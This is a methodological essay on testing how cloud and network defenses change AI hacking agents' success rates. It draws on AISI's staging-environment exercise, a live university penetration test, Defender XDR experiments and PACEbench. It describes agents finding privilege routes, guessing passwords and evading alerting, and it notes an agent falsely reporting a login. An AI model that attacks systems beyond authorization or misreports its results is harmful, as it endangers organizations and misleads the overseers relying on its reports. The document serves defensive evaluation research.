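Many organizations keep a staging environment, a separate copy of their systems where they try out changes before making them in production, the version people use. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, AISI describes testing AI models on the staging copy of the research platform it runs on AWS. This copy had the same defenses and detection systems as production but no real data, and the exercise did not disrupt any users.

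Over two weeks, AISI's teams tried three methods. They had a model review the source code, ran a model as an autonomous agent, and had a security researcher direct a model and approve each of its actions. The second and third methods both uncovered a serious setup error that nobody had noticed. An ordinary user could combine five steps to reach other users' work and data. One model found this route for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

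AISI also reported that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and ran sensors on the machines, flagged some of the agent's more aggressive behavior, including repeated attempts to use credentials. It also flagged unexpected traffic from the staging environment, which might have been harder to notice in production among the activity of real researchers.

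This is good evidence that current models can find serious flaws in a real organization's defended cloud systems. The exercise started inside the system with a researcher's access, so it provides no evidence about the login. AISI did not report how many attempts each model made or how many succeeded. It ran the exercise to fix its own platform, and one successful attack was enough for that.

### A live university network

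*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of AI agents on a large university's computer science network, which had real users. The researchers were from Stanford University, Carnegie Mellon University and the company Gray Swan AI. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets (sections of the network). Seven subnets were open to the internet, and the other five were accessible only through a virtual private network, an encrypted connection for authorized users.

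The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to take part and asked them to work for at least 10 hours. The agents included ARTEMIS, which the researchers had built and which uses a supervising model to assign tasks to other models that work in parallel. Two versions of ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours each, but only the first 10 hours of each run counted. Participants earned points for each valid flaw based on its technical difficulty and severity.

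| Agent | Valid findings | Score | Professionals outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 | 9 of 10 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | 5 of 10 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | 2 of 10 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 | 0 of 10 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 | 0 of 10 |

The best professional scored 111.4. Three other agents found nothing, because two refused the task and one stalled early. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour and the stronger version $59, close to the researchers' figure of $60 for a professional. Each version ran only once, and the researchers say the samples were too small for meaningful statistical tests. The models are also more than a year old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

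Login tests need the server's own records because an agent's report can be wrong. In one of its false findings, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

### Which defenses the university left on

The university required firewalls on individual machines, prompt security updates and monthly scans for known flaws. It required intrusion detection, advanced endpoint protection and central logging only on systems it classed as moderate or high risk. A central system checked logins, but every participant received an account with student permissions, so none had to break in to get one.

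The staff also knew about the test, and they manually approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that "authentic defensive conditions were absent." The scores therefore show what the agents and professionals could find on a real network whose defenders let them continue. It is unknown how far any of them would have got against the university's usual response.

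Some of this restraint was necessary for safety. A researcher watched every agent's session and could stop it by ending the program, shutting down the machine or disconnecting it, while an IT employee monitored the network. The rules prohibited service outages, account lockouts and attempts to deceive users, and the researchers observed no violations. But an agent that has to avoid locking accounts cannot test a lockout policy the way an attacker would. That test could be run in a dedicated tenant with invented employees, where a lockout harms nobody.

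An organization could make a live test more realistic by telling only a few managers about it and letting its security team respond as usual. The team might then spend days on a false emergency or disconnect machines that people need. If the team stopped the agent in the first hour, the organization would learn that its defenses had worked together, but nothing about the later stages of the attack.

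### The limits of an owner's consent

An organization can authorize tests of its own systems, but not of its suppliers'. The security company Sophos warns that an agent testing its owner's systems may also attack suppliers without anyone's permission. Lin and colleagues put outside vendors and cloud providers off limits, which protected those companies but excluded cloud login services from the most realistic of these tests. Testers who want to include a cloud login service also need to follow the vendor's rules on security testing.

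A live network is also a poor baseline for comparing models. The ten professionals found 49 different flaws, most of which only one or two of them had noticed, so there were probably others that nobody found, and a score on such a network has no known maximum. Before the study appeared, the university fixed all the flaws that participants had found, so a newer model tested there would face a harder target. Lin and colleagues suggest building working copies of such networks for future tests. AISI's staging environment is closer to that idea because AISI defines the platform in code and could in principle rebuild the old version, flaws included, for each new model.

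## Can a test with defenses be repeated under the same conditions?

Testers can rebuild the same machines from code every time, but a test with defenses also depends on conditions the code doesn't set, such as a vendor's records about the agent's internet address. Testers can repeat the conditions almost exactly if every defense runs on their own machines, but only approximately if some defenses rely on a vendor's cloud service.

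### What one run leaves behind for the next

An agent that guesses passwords may leave accounts locked for the next run. Inside the range, testers can fix this by restoring each simulated machine from a snapshot, or saved copy, before each run. This resets Keycloak's lockouts and removes anything the last agent installed. But it doesn't affect the vendors' servers, so an Entra ID account stays locked, and an IP address that reCAPTCHA has linked to automated traffic keeps its bad reputation.

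Some Microsoft risk detections may take 48 hours to appear in reports, according to *Microsoft risky activities*, a help page from the software company Kaseya. An attack on Monday could therefore raise the risk level of an employee's account in the middle of a Tuesday run, even if testers had confirmed that morning that the account was clean. The risk level can also fall between runs, because Microsoft sometimes dismisses an alert after deciding that the login was safe.

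Using a fresh tenant for each run removes these leftovers, but it also removes the history that risk-based login needs. Testers can instead prepare several tenants with similar histories and use each one once, though each tenant then requires its own licenses and month of scripted logins. Changing tenants also doesn't solve the problem of the agent's internet address, which testers must either replace or leave unused for a long time between runs.

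Defenses that learn what normal traffic looks like have a similar problem, since one agent's attack may become part of the traffic they learn from. Testers can save and restore the exceptions from Naxsi's learning phase, but not a profile that a cloud vendor keeps on its own servers.

### Changes the vendor makes

In April 2026, Google made reCAPTCHA part of a larger product, Google Cloud Fraud Defense. In *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, Zhen (2026) told existing customers that they would move automatically and keep the same site keys and integrations. The new product can block visitors by the type of automation they use, and it has a QR-code challenge meant to bring a human into the process. A test page from March would have kept working unedited in May, so the testers would have had no record of the change in their own code.

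Ousat and colleagues finished their experiments before this move. They say the verification process they studied remained in place after the rebranding, but the same process can still produce different scores. Roy (2026), a Google engineer, explains in *How Google Cloud Fraud Defense Leverages AI/ML to Protect The Internet* that many machine-learning models contribute to each score and that Google replaces them continuously, sometimes within weeks, without customers seeing the replacements.

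Google adjusts the final scores so that a website's existing cutoff keeps working. A shop that blocks everyone below 0.3 should continue to block about the same share of real customers. This helps the shop more than it helps testers, because each new model also pushes sophisticated bots into lower scores, according to Roy. An agent that scored 0.4 in March could score 0.2 in May with the same browser and account.

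Microsoft's identity service has changed in similar ways. *Announcing Improved Identity Protection Signal Quality and Visibility* (Simons, 2021) reports that one set of improvements cut alerts about low-risk logins by more than 60%. The effect of a lockout threshold can also change while the number stays the same. An older Microsoft page, *Configure smart lockout thresholds*, explains that each data center counted failed logins separately, so an attacker who reached three of them could make 30 guesses against a threshold of 10. Microsoft now synchronizes lockouts across data centers, although the number of failures it allows still varies slightly from the threshold. Two tests run a few years apart with the same threshold may therefore have allowed very different numbers of guesses.

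Testers can't keep a cloud service on one version, but they can watch for changes. Before each run, a script and a person could each visit the protected page with a fixed browser, account and address. A sudden change in the score Google gives either visit would suggest that the service had changed. However, Google could get better at recognizing AI agents without changing the score of a simple script, and the visits add to the page's history, which could affect later scores. For Entra ID, Microsoft offers a What If tool that shows which policies would apply to a given login. Testers can use it to detect an edited policy, but not a new method of estimating risk.

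### Old versions and missing features

A laboratory can pin self-hosted products, which means installing exactly the same version each time. If it pins Keycloak and the Core Rule Set, it can test next year's model against this year's defenses, and any improvement will come from the model. But companies will have moved to newer versions by then, so the results will apply less and less to them. The laboratory can occasionally update the range and run the same older model on both versions to estimate roughly how much harder or easier the update made the test.

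Updates can also break a range. Older Windows domain controllers assumed that accounts could use RC4, an old encryption method, but newer ones do not. KBY Technologies' *Kerberos KDC_ERR_ETYPE_NOTSUPP (0xE) After RC4 Is Disabled* (2026) describes how logins to a service then fail for every user if the service's account has only RC4 keys. If this happened to a file server, an agent that needed the server might fail, and the testers might credit a defense for the failure. They should have a simulated employee use every important service after each update.

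Some protections depend on the physical computer's hardware. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, Credential Guard relies on the processor's virtualization features and also uses Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine. AISI had to turn Credential Guard off in Zero Energy. Two laboratories could build a network from the same scripts and end up with different protections because they rented different machines. Physical computers would solve this, but they take longer to reset than simulated ones. At a minimum, testers should include each protection in their control checks.

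### Endpoint protection that makes its own decisions

The best-documented case of a vendor's product changing the conditions of an experiment comes from the security company Horizon3.ai. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) describes nine days of automated attacks by the company's product, NodeZero, on an eight-machine version of the practice network GOAD. Microsoft Defender XDR protected the machines. The researchers compared two language models as defenders, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cisco's much smaller Foundation-Sec-8B. Each model chose which Defender protections to turn on.

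Each of the four experiments started with automated checks, such as whether every machine was reachable and had Defender running. NodeZero then attacked the network before either model had changed anything, which gave both models the same baseline. Each model separately chose some protections, NodeZero attacked again, and the model used the records of that attack to choose more. The experiments included four baseline attacks and 16 later ones.

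Besides the protections the models could choose, Defender has an automatic response that can restrict a user's account or isolate a machine. Microsoft does not reveal how Defender decides when to do this. In the 16 later attacks, this response produced 4,707 of the 4,758 recorded blocks, or about 99%, so almost none of them can be credited to the language models. The automatic response's true share may be somewhat lower, because Defender reports every automatic block but reports a chosen rule's activity on any one process at most once an hour.

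Earlier runs also affected the automatic response. In the first trials, old alerts built up until Defender classed the machines as high risk. It then shut down NodeZero's attacks so early that several runs in a row recorded almost nothing. If the researchers hadn't investigated, they could have concluded that the protections were excellent.

They therefore added a cleanup that restored the machines' settings, closed old alerts and ended any isolation. A person still had to release restricted user accounts, because Microsoft offered no automated way to do it. They also turned off Defender's cloud-delivered protection, since Microsoft could change it during the experiment. This made the runs easier to compare but made the product less like the version many customers use. They left the automatic response fully on, which is the default setting.

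The table shows how many automatic blocks of the two main kinds occurred in each experiment's baseline attack and in the last attack on each model's defenses.

| Experiment | Baseline | Last attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Last attack, Foundation-Sec-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 991 | 305 | 303 |
| 2 | 111 | 387 | 86 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 71 | 34 | 924 |

The baselines of 111 and 991 came from attacks two days apart, on the same lab with the same settings. Prinos and Brush attribute the increase to changes in Defender's automatic behavior, and new types of block did appear in those two days. But the researchers had not yet introduced the full cleanup, so leftover alerts could explain some of the increase.

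The fourth experiment is harder to explain because it came after the cleanup began. Foundation-Sec-8B made only one choice, to leave a protection off, and that was already the default. The network was set up as it had been for the baseline, yet Defender made 924 blocks instead of 71. NodeZero doesn't follow exactly the same route each time, so the attack may account for part of the difference. But the two runs produced similar numbers of recorded events, 3,377 and 3,136, so NodeZero probably wasn't much more active in the fourth experiment.

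The study covers one lab, one attacker and one vendor, and it can't separate Defender's changes from NodeZero's. It is still strong evidence that a single baseline is not enough. Prinos and Brush recommend reporting the automatic response separately from the protections under test, and further experiments with parts of the product turned off. Their results may also depend on the account NodeZero started from, since Defender repeatedly restricted that account and almost no others.

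### Spreading the runs over time

Suppose a laboratory does ten runs without a bot defense one week and ten runs with it the next. Over the weekend, the AI company updates the model behind the agent. The two groups now differ in both the defense and the model, so the laboratory can't tell which one changed the results.

If the laboratory had interleaved the runs, with five defended and five undefended each week, the update would have affected both groups equally. Interleaving also helps reveal changes in the defense itself. If the agent succeeds in four of five undefended runs in both weeks, but its successes in defended runs fall from three to none, the defense has probably become stricter, although five runs are very few.

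Interleaving does not stop one run from affecting the next, so testers still have to reset the network between runs. They should also vary the order. If a defended run always follows an undefended one from the same address, it starts with whatever reputation the earlier run gave that address.

Some defenses are poorly suited to being switched on and off often. Azure's protection against floods of requests blocks nothing for its first 24 hours, so a laboratory that turned it off and on every day might never test it. The laboratory could instead run two copies of the network at the same time, one with the defense always on and one without it. It would then need to check that the agent does equally well on both copies when the defense is off.

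### Public and private ranges

Anyone can install GOAD and check another team's result, and someone will probably find a mistake in a public range. But AI models can also learn a public range during training. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* notes that many of the hacking tests that still challenge models depend on documented flaws, public write-ups or known attack paths. A model that has read a solution may succeed partly from memory, and a newer model may look more capable only because more solutions were online when its developer trained it.

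A private range such as Zero Energy avoids most of this, but outsiders have to trust its owner. The public knows about the router error because AISI found it and chose to disclose it. A less careful laboratory might have reported the same 12 successes as break-ins from outside, and nobody else could have corrected the mistake.

A laboratory can let a few outside experts inspect a private range, or publish it once models solve it every time. It could also publish a program that generates networks and keep the particular networks secret. *ScenarioForge* (2026) describes a system that turned all 50 written requests in its benchmark into working networks, while a leading language model without the system managed at most 41. Other teams could inspect such a program and generate their own networks. Working networks may still differ in how hard they are to attack, so testers would need many networks,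 or repeated runs of one reference model, to compare results fairly.

### What to publish

The owner of a private range can still publish most of its settings. Prinos and Brush point out that MITRE, a research organization that tests endpoint protection products, does not disclose the policy changes vendors make to improve their scores, so a customer who buys one of those products can't reproduce the version that earned the score.

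Another team would need the following facts to rebuild a defended test:

| Fact | Details |
|---|---|
| Versions | The version of every self-hosted product, the date of the last security updates, and the license tier of each cloud service |
| Rule sets and thresholds | The WAF's rules, paranoia level and blocking threshold, the bot-score cutoff, and the number of failed logins before a lockout |
| Policies | Who needs a second factor, what happens at each risk level, and whether each protection blocks or only logs |
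| Exceptions | Every WAF exception, excluded account and trusted address |
| Missing features | Protections that were off or could not run, with the reason |
| Starting conditions | The agent's account, browser and type of internet address, and the age and login history of the tenant |
| Dates | When each run started and ended, and the results of the reference visits before it |
| Reset procedure | What the testers restored, what they cleared by hand, how long they waited, and what they could not reset |

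Dates matter most for cloud services, which rarely give customers a version number for their detection models. A second team should repeat the first team's undefended runs and reference visits before testing anything new. If the results differ from the first team's, the second team has not reproduced the original conditions, even if its settings match.

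## How should the effect of a defense on an AI's success be measured?

Once testers can hold a network's conditions steady, they can measure a defense with a paired test, which compares two groups of runs, called arms, that differ only in whether the defense is on. The undefended arm matters because an agent that fails behind a web application firewall (WAF) might have failed without one.

### The fall in the success rate

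Suppose an agent attacks a staff portal 20 times without MFA and 20 times with it. The agent succeeds in 16 of the runs without MFA and 6 of the runs with it. Its success rate falls by 50 percentage points, from 80% to 30%.

Chance affects both rates, so testers should also report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. The usual method starts with the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance:

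Standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 20) = 0.136

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 27 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 23 to 77 points. MFA clearly helps in this setup, but it might prevent anywhere from about a quarter to about three quarters of the attacks. Halving the margin would take four times as many runs.

This formula is only approximate for so few runs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that it needs many independent samples, which tests of language models rarely have, and that Bayesian methods and better-suited traditional methods are much more reliable. One such method builds on the Wilson interval, a formula for a single success rate that works better for small samples. For the MFA example, this method gives a range of 19 to 70 points.

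No formula gives a reliable margin of error if the runs influence one another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that were true of the MFA example, the margin would be 44 to 67 points instead of 27, and at the upper end the results would be consistent with MFA having no effect. Standard errors may be more or less accurate in hacking tests than in typical evaluations, but runs that share accounts or an internet address are especially likely to influence one another.

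The ratio of the two success rates is also useful. In the example it is 30/80, or 0.375, which means that MFA stopped 62.5% of the attacks that would have succeeded. A weaker model whose success rate falls from 40% to 15% loses 25 points, but its ratio is the same. Testers who compared only the point differences might conclude that MFA works half as well against the weaker model, when the drop is smaller because that model had fewer successes without MFA.

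If a test has many tasks, testers can compare results with and without the defense task by task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this for comparing two models on the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to one model with and without a defense. Some tasks are hard in both conditions, and a task-by-task comparison removes that variation. Suppose an agent solves 24 of 40 tasks without a defense and 16 with it. If nine tasks went from solved to unsolved and one went the other way, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. If 20 tasks went from solved to unsolved and 12 went the other way, the totals would be the same, but a split that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Testers should therefore publish the result for each task as well as the totals.

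### When every defended run fails

Testers can calculate how much a run of failures proves. If the agent's true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that is still plausible:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures in a row | Success rates the failures rule out |
|---|---|
| 5 | Above 45% |
| 12 | Above 22% |
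| 20 | Above 14% |
| 59 | Above 5% |
| 299 | Above 1% |

An agent that gets in four times out of ten could still fail five times in a row. Even 59 straight failures may not reassure a company if attackers can easily retry, since an agent with a 5% chance per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition between AI agents that attacked and defended identical machines. The attacking agents failed in all four attempts on machines with an SQL injection flaw. The researchers calculated that the true success rate could be as high as 49% and warned against strong conclusions. Elsewhere, however, they say that agents struggle with such attacks, which four failures are too few to establish.

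### Extra time and tokens

A defense can also make an attack slower or more expensive without preventing it. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports one scenario in which an AI defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three, although the attacker still took over several machines. A test that recorded only whether the attacker got in would have missed the slowdown.

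Testers can calculate the tokens used per success by dividing all the tokens used in an arm by its number of successes. Suppose each run in the MFA example is capped at 100 million tokens, and failed runs continue until they reach the cap. The 20 undefended runs use 1 billion tokens in total, or 62.5 million per success. The defended runs use 1.8 billion, or 300 million per success. At about $2.30 per million tokens, roughly what GPT-6.2 Astra cost on Zero Energy, the cost of a successful attack rises from $144 to $690.

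The failed runs belong in this calculation because an attacker has to pay for them too. In this example, MFA raised the cost of an attack almost fivefold. The successful runs alone averaged 37.5 million tokens without MFA and 67 million with it, so comparing only those would suggest that the cost less than doubled.

### Equal budgets in both arms

The token budget can determine whether a defense seems to work. Suppose every undefended attack needs 60 million tokens and a defense adds 30 million. The defense cuts the success rate from 100% to zero if the budget is 80 million tokens, but doesn't change it if the budget is 100 million. Readers therefore can't interpret either result without knowing the budget.

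If defended and undefended runs have different budgets, the result mixes the effect of the defense with the effect of the budget. This can happen by accident, because defended runs tend to take longer and a deadline for the whole experiment may cut off more of them. A time limit also doesn't guarantee equal numbers of tokens. In the competition that Balassone and colleagues studied, both teams used the same model and had 15 minutes per match, but one team's agents read 36% more tokens over the whole study. A token cap doesn't guarantee equal time either, since an agent waiting for a 15-minute account lockout to end uses almost no tokens. Testers should therefore limit and report both time and tokens.

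The number of attempts is part of the budget too. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as solved if an agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts. This reasonably represents a persistent attacker, but it changes the apparent effect of a defense. If a defense cuts the success rate per attempt from 80% to 30%, the chance of at least one success in three independent attempts falls from 99% to 66%, a drop of about 33 points instead of 50.

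Giving an AI the same number of tokens with and without the defense may still not equalize effort between the two arms. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research in which attackers improved an agent's performance by more than 40% within a fixed computing budget. Testers who spend weeks refining an agent's instructions on the undefended network, then switch on a defense, may be measuring how badly those instructions fit the new situation. To learn how an attacker who had prepared for the defense would do, they could refine the instructions separately for each arm, with equal effort. A test with fixed instructions measures something different, so testers should report which kind they ran.

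Testers can avoid depending on a single token cap by showing how results change as the agent uses more tokens. AISI did this for The Last Ones, plotting the average number of completed steps against tokens used. For three of the older models, it averaged results over 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so those curves are less certain beyond 10 million tokens.

A shorter summary should at least state the token limit. For example, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, "given a 2.5M token limit."

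### The stage at which runs stop

A lower success rate doesn't show that the defense stopped the agent at the expected point. Of the 14 failed runs with MFA, perhaps nine stopped at the request for a second factor and five never found a working password. MFA can't have stopped those five, because they never reached it. Testers can use the login system's records to see where each run stopped, and can compare the five with the four failures in the undefended arm.

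Chen and colleagues designed a scoring system to measure how a defense affects an AI agent's success. Their tasks give an agent limited access to a machine and test whether it can keep that access after events such as restarts. The agent has to pass six stages in order, and it gets no credit for a later stage if it failed an earlier one. With the researchers' standard setup and no added defenses, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the first stage, producing a valid file or setting, on 75% of the tasks. It passed the second, getting the system to accept that file or setting, on 56%, and the last on 45%. The largest drop between stages was from the first to the second, which a single success rate would not have shown.

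### Entry and what follows

Testers can also divide a whole attack into breaking in and everything afterward. The chance of completing the attack is then:

Full success rate = entry rate × success rate after entry

If an agent breaks in 20% of the time and completes the rest of the attack 90% of the time once inside, it succeeds in 18% of full attacks. If the company then added MFA that halved the entry rate, the full success rate would fall to 9%. A test that starts the agent inside would give a success rate of 90% both before and after the change.

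In the competition that Balassone and colleagues studied, 13 of 46 attacking agents gained access to the opposing machine, six of those captured an ordinary user's flag, and one of those six captured the flag that required full control. The success rates for the three steps were 28%, 46% and 17%, so 2% of the agents completed all three. The 15-minute limit probably accounts for part of the decline across steps, since an agent that got in late had little time left.

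When testers measure the two parts in separate experiments, the agents that start inside must have the access a successful intruder would have. An agent that breaks in through the portal may hold one salesperson's account, whereas testers may give the inside agent more access. The intruder has also used up some of its budget and may have alerted the security team. Testers can run a few complete attacks from outside to check whether the calculated 18% is realistic.

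Uncertainty in the entry rate also limits how precise the result can be. If the 20% came from four successes in 20 runs, its Wilson interval is 8% to 42%. Even if the 90% were exact, the full success rate could be from about 7% to 37%.

### Testing several defenses together

Real companies use several defenses, and the number of percentage points by which each one lowers an AI agent's success rate depends on the others. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time against a target with no defenses, and two defenses each block half of the attacks that reach them. The first defense lowers the success rate by 40 points, to 40%, and the second lowers it by only 20 more, to 20%, because fewer attacks reach it.

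Defenses can also overlap or depend on each other. The table below gives invented success rates for two networks. In the first, the login is the only way in, and both a lockout and MFA protect it. In the second, MFA protects the login and a WAF protects a flawed web application. The agent uses whichever way in is open.

| Defenses on | Lockout and MFA on one way in | WAF and MFA on separate ways in |
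|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 80% |
| MFA only | 10% | 80% |
| The other defense only | 10% | 80% |
| Both | 10% | 10% |

Testers often evaluate several defenses by running the network with all of them on, with all of them off, and with one removed at a time. In the first network, removing either defense alone changes nothing, so testers might conclude that both are useless, although removing both raises the success rate by 70 points. In the second network, removing either defense alone raises the success rate by 70 points. Adding these two effects gives 140 points, twice the effect of removing both.

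One-at-a-time removal shows what a company would lose by dropping one defense and keeping the others, but not what that defense would achieve alone. It takes far fewer runs than testing every combination. With four defenses, testers need six versions of the network instead of 16, so at 20 runs per version they need 120 runs instead of 320. If removing a defense seems to make no difference, they can add a version that lacks both that defense and another that protects the same entry point.

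More comparisons also raise the chance of a false alarm. If testers compare four reduced sets of defenses with the full set and use the usual 5% threshold each time, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach about 19%. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 1.25% for each. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, corrected for all 36 possible comparisons in a public ranking of nine language models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant.

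### Control checks

The three control checks for a WAF also work for other defenses. Before the first run, testers confirm that ordinary users can get in, that the defense blocks a known attack, and that no route bypasses it. For MFA, the known attack can be a login with the right password and no second factor.

The last check has to be thorough. According to AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, Zero Energy's router error exposed protected services to connections that falsely appeared to come from inside the range. An ordinary connection attempt might therefore not have revealed the error.

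Testers should repeat the checks after each run, because a defense may have stopped working partway through. If it did, the logs can help them decide whether the agent disabled it or it failed for another reason. Disabling the defense is a real success for the agent, but if the defense failed for another reason, the run should be excluded from both arms.

Testers can also check the experiment as a whole by comparing two undefended arms. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which describes a method for detecting changes in a model's behavior, includes an equivalent null test that compares two samples of the same model. A large difference between the undefended arms would mean that something other than the defense is affecting the results, as probably happened in Prinos and Brush's baseline attacks. The earlier method on which the paper builds also uses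 positive controls, which are conditions with a known effect. In a hacking test, testers could disconnect the portal completely, which should reduce the agent's recorded success rate to zero if the scoring is correct.

Testers can decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as no effect. Suppose the agent succeeds in 16 of 20 runs without a defense and 14 of 20 with it. The difference is not statistically significant, but the rough 95% interval runs from a fall of 37 percentage points to a rise of 17, so the defense could still be valuable. If the testers had decided beforehand that only effects under 10 points were negligible, they would need many more runs before they could call the defense useless.

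### Keeping the service available

Disconnecting a company's login portal would reduce an agent's success rate to zero, but employees couldn't log in either. Testers should therefore measure ordinary users' success as well as the agent's, both with the defense on and with it off. If simulated employees complete 198 of 200 logins with the defense off and 140 with it on, the defense blocks almost a third of legitimate logins, and few companies would keep it even if it stopped the agent.

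The competition that Balassone and colleagues studied shows how much this requirement can matter. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines. Each team had one agent defending its machine and another attacking the opponent's, all using Claude Sonnet 4. The platform regularly checked whether each machine's services still worked.

| Measure of success | Rate among 46 teams |
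|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept services fully available | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and the opponent never got in | 15.2% |

The defenders succeeded almost twice as often as the attackers by the loosest measure, a statistically significant difference. When the defenders also had to keep their services available, their success rate fell by more than half and the difference was no longer significant. Defenders often changed settings that were already fine, and some of these changes interrupted the service.

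The researchers describe the stricter results as near parity, but their data don't support a claim that strong. With services kept available, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a 22-point advantage for attackers to a 14-point advantage for defenders. They also argue that treating attack and defense results as independent made their significance test more cautious. This is true only if attackers and defenders tend to succeed in the same matches, which they might not do when one side's repair blocks the other's attack.

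The strictest measure is hard to interpret because a defender could meet its last condition just because the attacker was incompetent. The study also had no matches without defending agents, so it can't show how many intrusions those agents prevented.

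## How much do results change when defenses are switched on?

No published study appears to show how much a login system or a web application firewall (WAF) lowers a current AI agent's success rate. The closest WAF study has no runs with the firewall off. Most of the other comparisons involve AI defenders, which change a network's settings and respond to attacks in progress. These defenders stopped the attacker completely in some runs and made no difference in others.

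### PACEbench

Liu and colleagues published PACEbench, a set of 32 hacking tasks, in October 2025. In 17 tasks, the agent attacks one web application with a known flaw. In another seven, it faces several applications at once, and in five it must break into one machine to reach the next. The last three put a flawed application behind a WAF, using ModSecurity with the Core Rule Set (CRS), Naxsi and Coraza. The agent had five attempts at each task and passed if it retrieved the flag at least once. Each attempt at a defended task could take up to 150 steps.

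All seven models failed all three defended tasks. The best model overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved seven of the 17 single-application tasks. The researchers concluded that the models of the time did not yet pose a general hacking threat.

The paper reports no runs on the defended applications with the WAF off. It describes each application's flaw only as simple and known, such as SQL injection, so readers can't check how the models did on the same flaw without a WAF. If these flaws were as hard for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the average single-application task, and its results on the three tasks were independent, it would fail all three about 20% of the time even without a WAF. If the tasks all used the same flaw, the figure would be 59%, because a model that couldn't exploit it once would fail all three. The flaws were supposed to be easy and several other capable models also failed, so the WAFs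 probably stopped some attacks, but the results can't be used to tell how many.

The testers could set each WAF to log requests without blocking them and repeat the attempts. This would give them a paired test with only 15 more attempts per model.

DeepSeek-R1 solved nothing in the benchmark, so its failures behind the WAFs are not evidence about WAFs. Even for a stronger model, 15 failed attempts rule out only success rates above about 18% per attempt. The paper's description of the firewalls gives no paranoia level or blocking threshold, so their strictness is unknown. Coraza can run the CRS, so two of the three tasks may have used the same rules.

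PACEbench combines the results into one score, with weights of 0.2 each for single-application tasks and defended tasks and 0.3 each for the other two groups. A model that solved every undefended task would score 0.8. Each defended task is worth 0.067, almost six times as much as a single-application task, so one success behind a WAF can move a weak model well up the ranking. The published table also contains at least one error. It gives GPT-5-mini's total as 0.185, but the component scores add up to 0.244, which would put the model just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 0.241.

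### The February 2026 rerun

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran PACEbench with ten newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Their report contradicts itself about the tasks defended by WAFs. According to the text, no model solved any of them, but the results table gives GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.1 a score of 0.333, which means one task out of three.

The table is probably right, because its totals are correct only if the three successes count. For example, MiniMax-M2.1's total is 0.153, and would be about 0.086 without its defended task. The text may repeat the October conclusion. But the table could still be wrong if someone entered the wrong numbers before calculating the totals.

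If the table is right, the October result held for about four months. The change would still be modest, since a model needed only one success in five attempts to pass a task. Success on the defended tasks also doesn't follow the models' general ability. Gemini 3 Pro solved eight of the 17 single-application tasks and no defended ones, while MiniMax-M2.1 solved six and one. With only three defended tasks, chance could easily explain that difference.

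The rerun also used a different agent, CAI. In October, the researchers' own agent had scored 65% higher overall than CAI with the same model, so any improvement since then probably came from the models, unless CAI itself had improved. The rerun had no runs with the WAF off either.

Liu and colleagues' October paper still says of the models that "none can bypass defenses" in the version published at a 2026 machine-learning conference. Its wider conclusion, that models were not yet a general threat, is out of date now that GPT-6.2 Astra has solved Zero Energy in every run. But Zero Energy had no comparison runs without defenses and did not measure the effect of a web application firewall. No published rerun of PACEbench appears to include Claude Mythos Preview, the Astra models or any other model released after January 2026.

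Newer benchmarks have not filled the gap. *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, an April 2026 survey of AI hacking systems, says tests of known flaws are only beginning to include defenses, and discusses PACEbench as the recent example. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) says agents do much worse in realistic settings with WAFs, unusual error messages and unstable networks, but it cites earlier work for this claim and does not separate the three causes.

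In the same paper, the researchers gave agents correct information about the earlier stage to test the later one, because an agent that never finds a flaw can't show whether it could have exploited it. Testers could do the same behind a WAF by telling the agent where the flaw is. If the agent fails when the WAF blocks requests but succeeds when the WAF only logs them, the WAF is stopping the exploit.

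### With and without a stolen login

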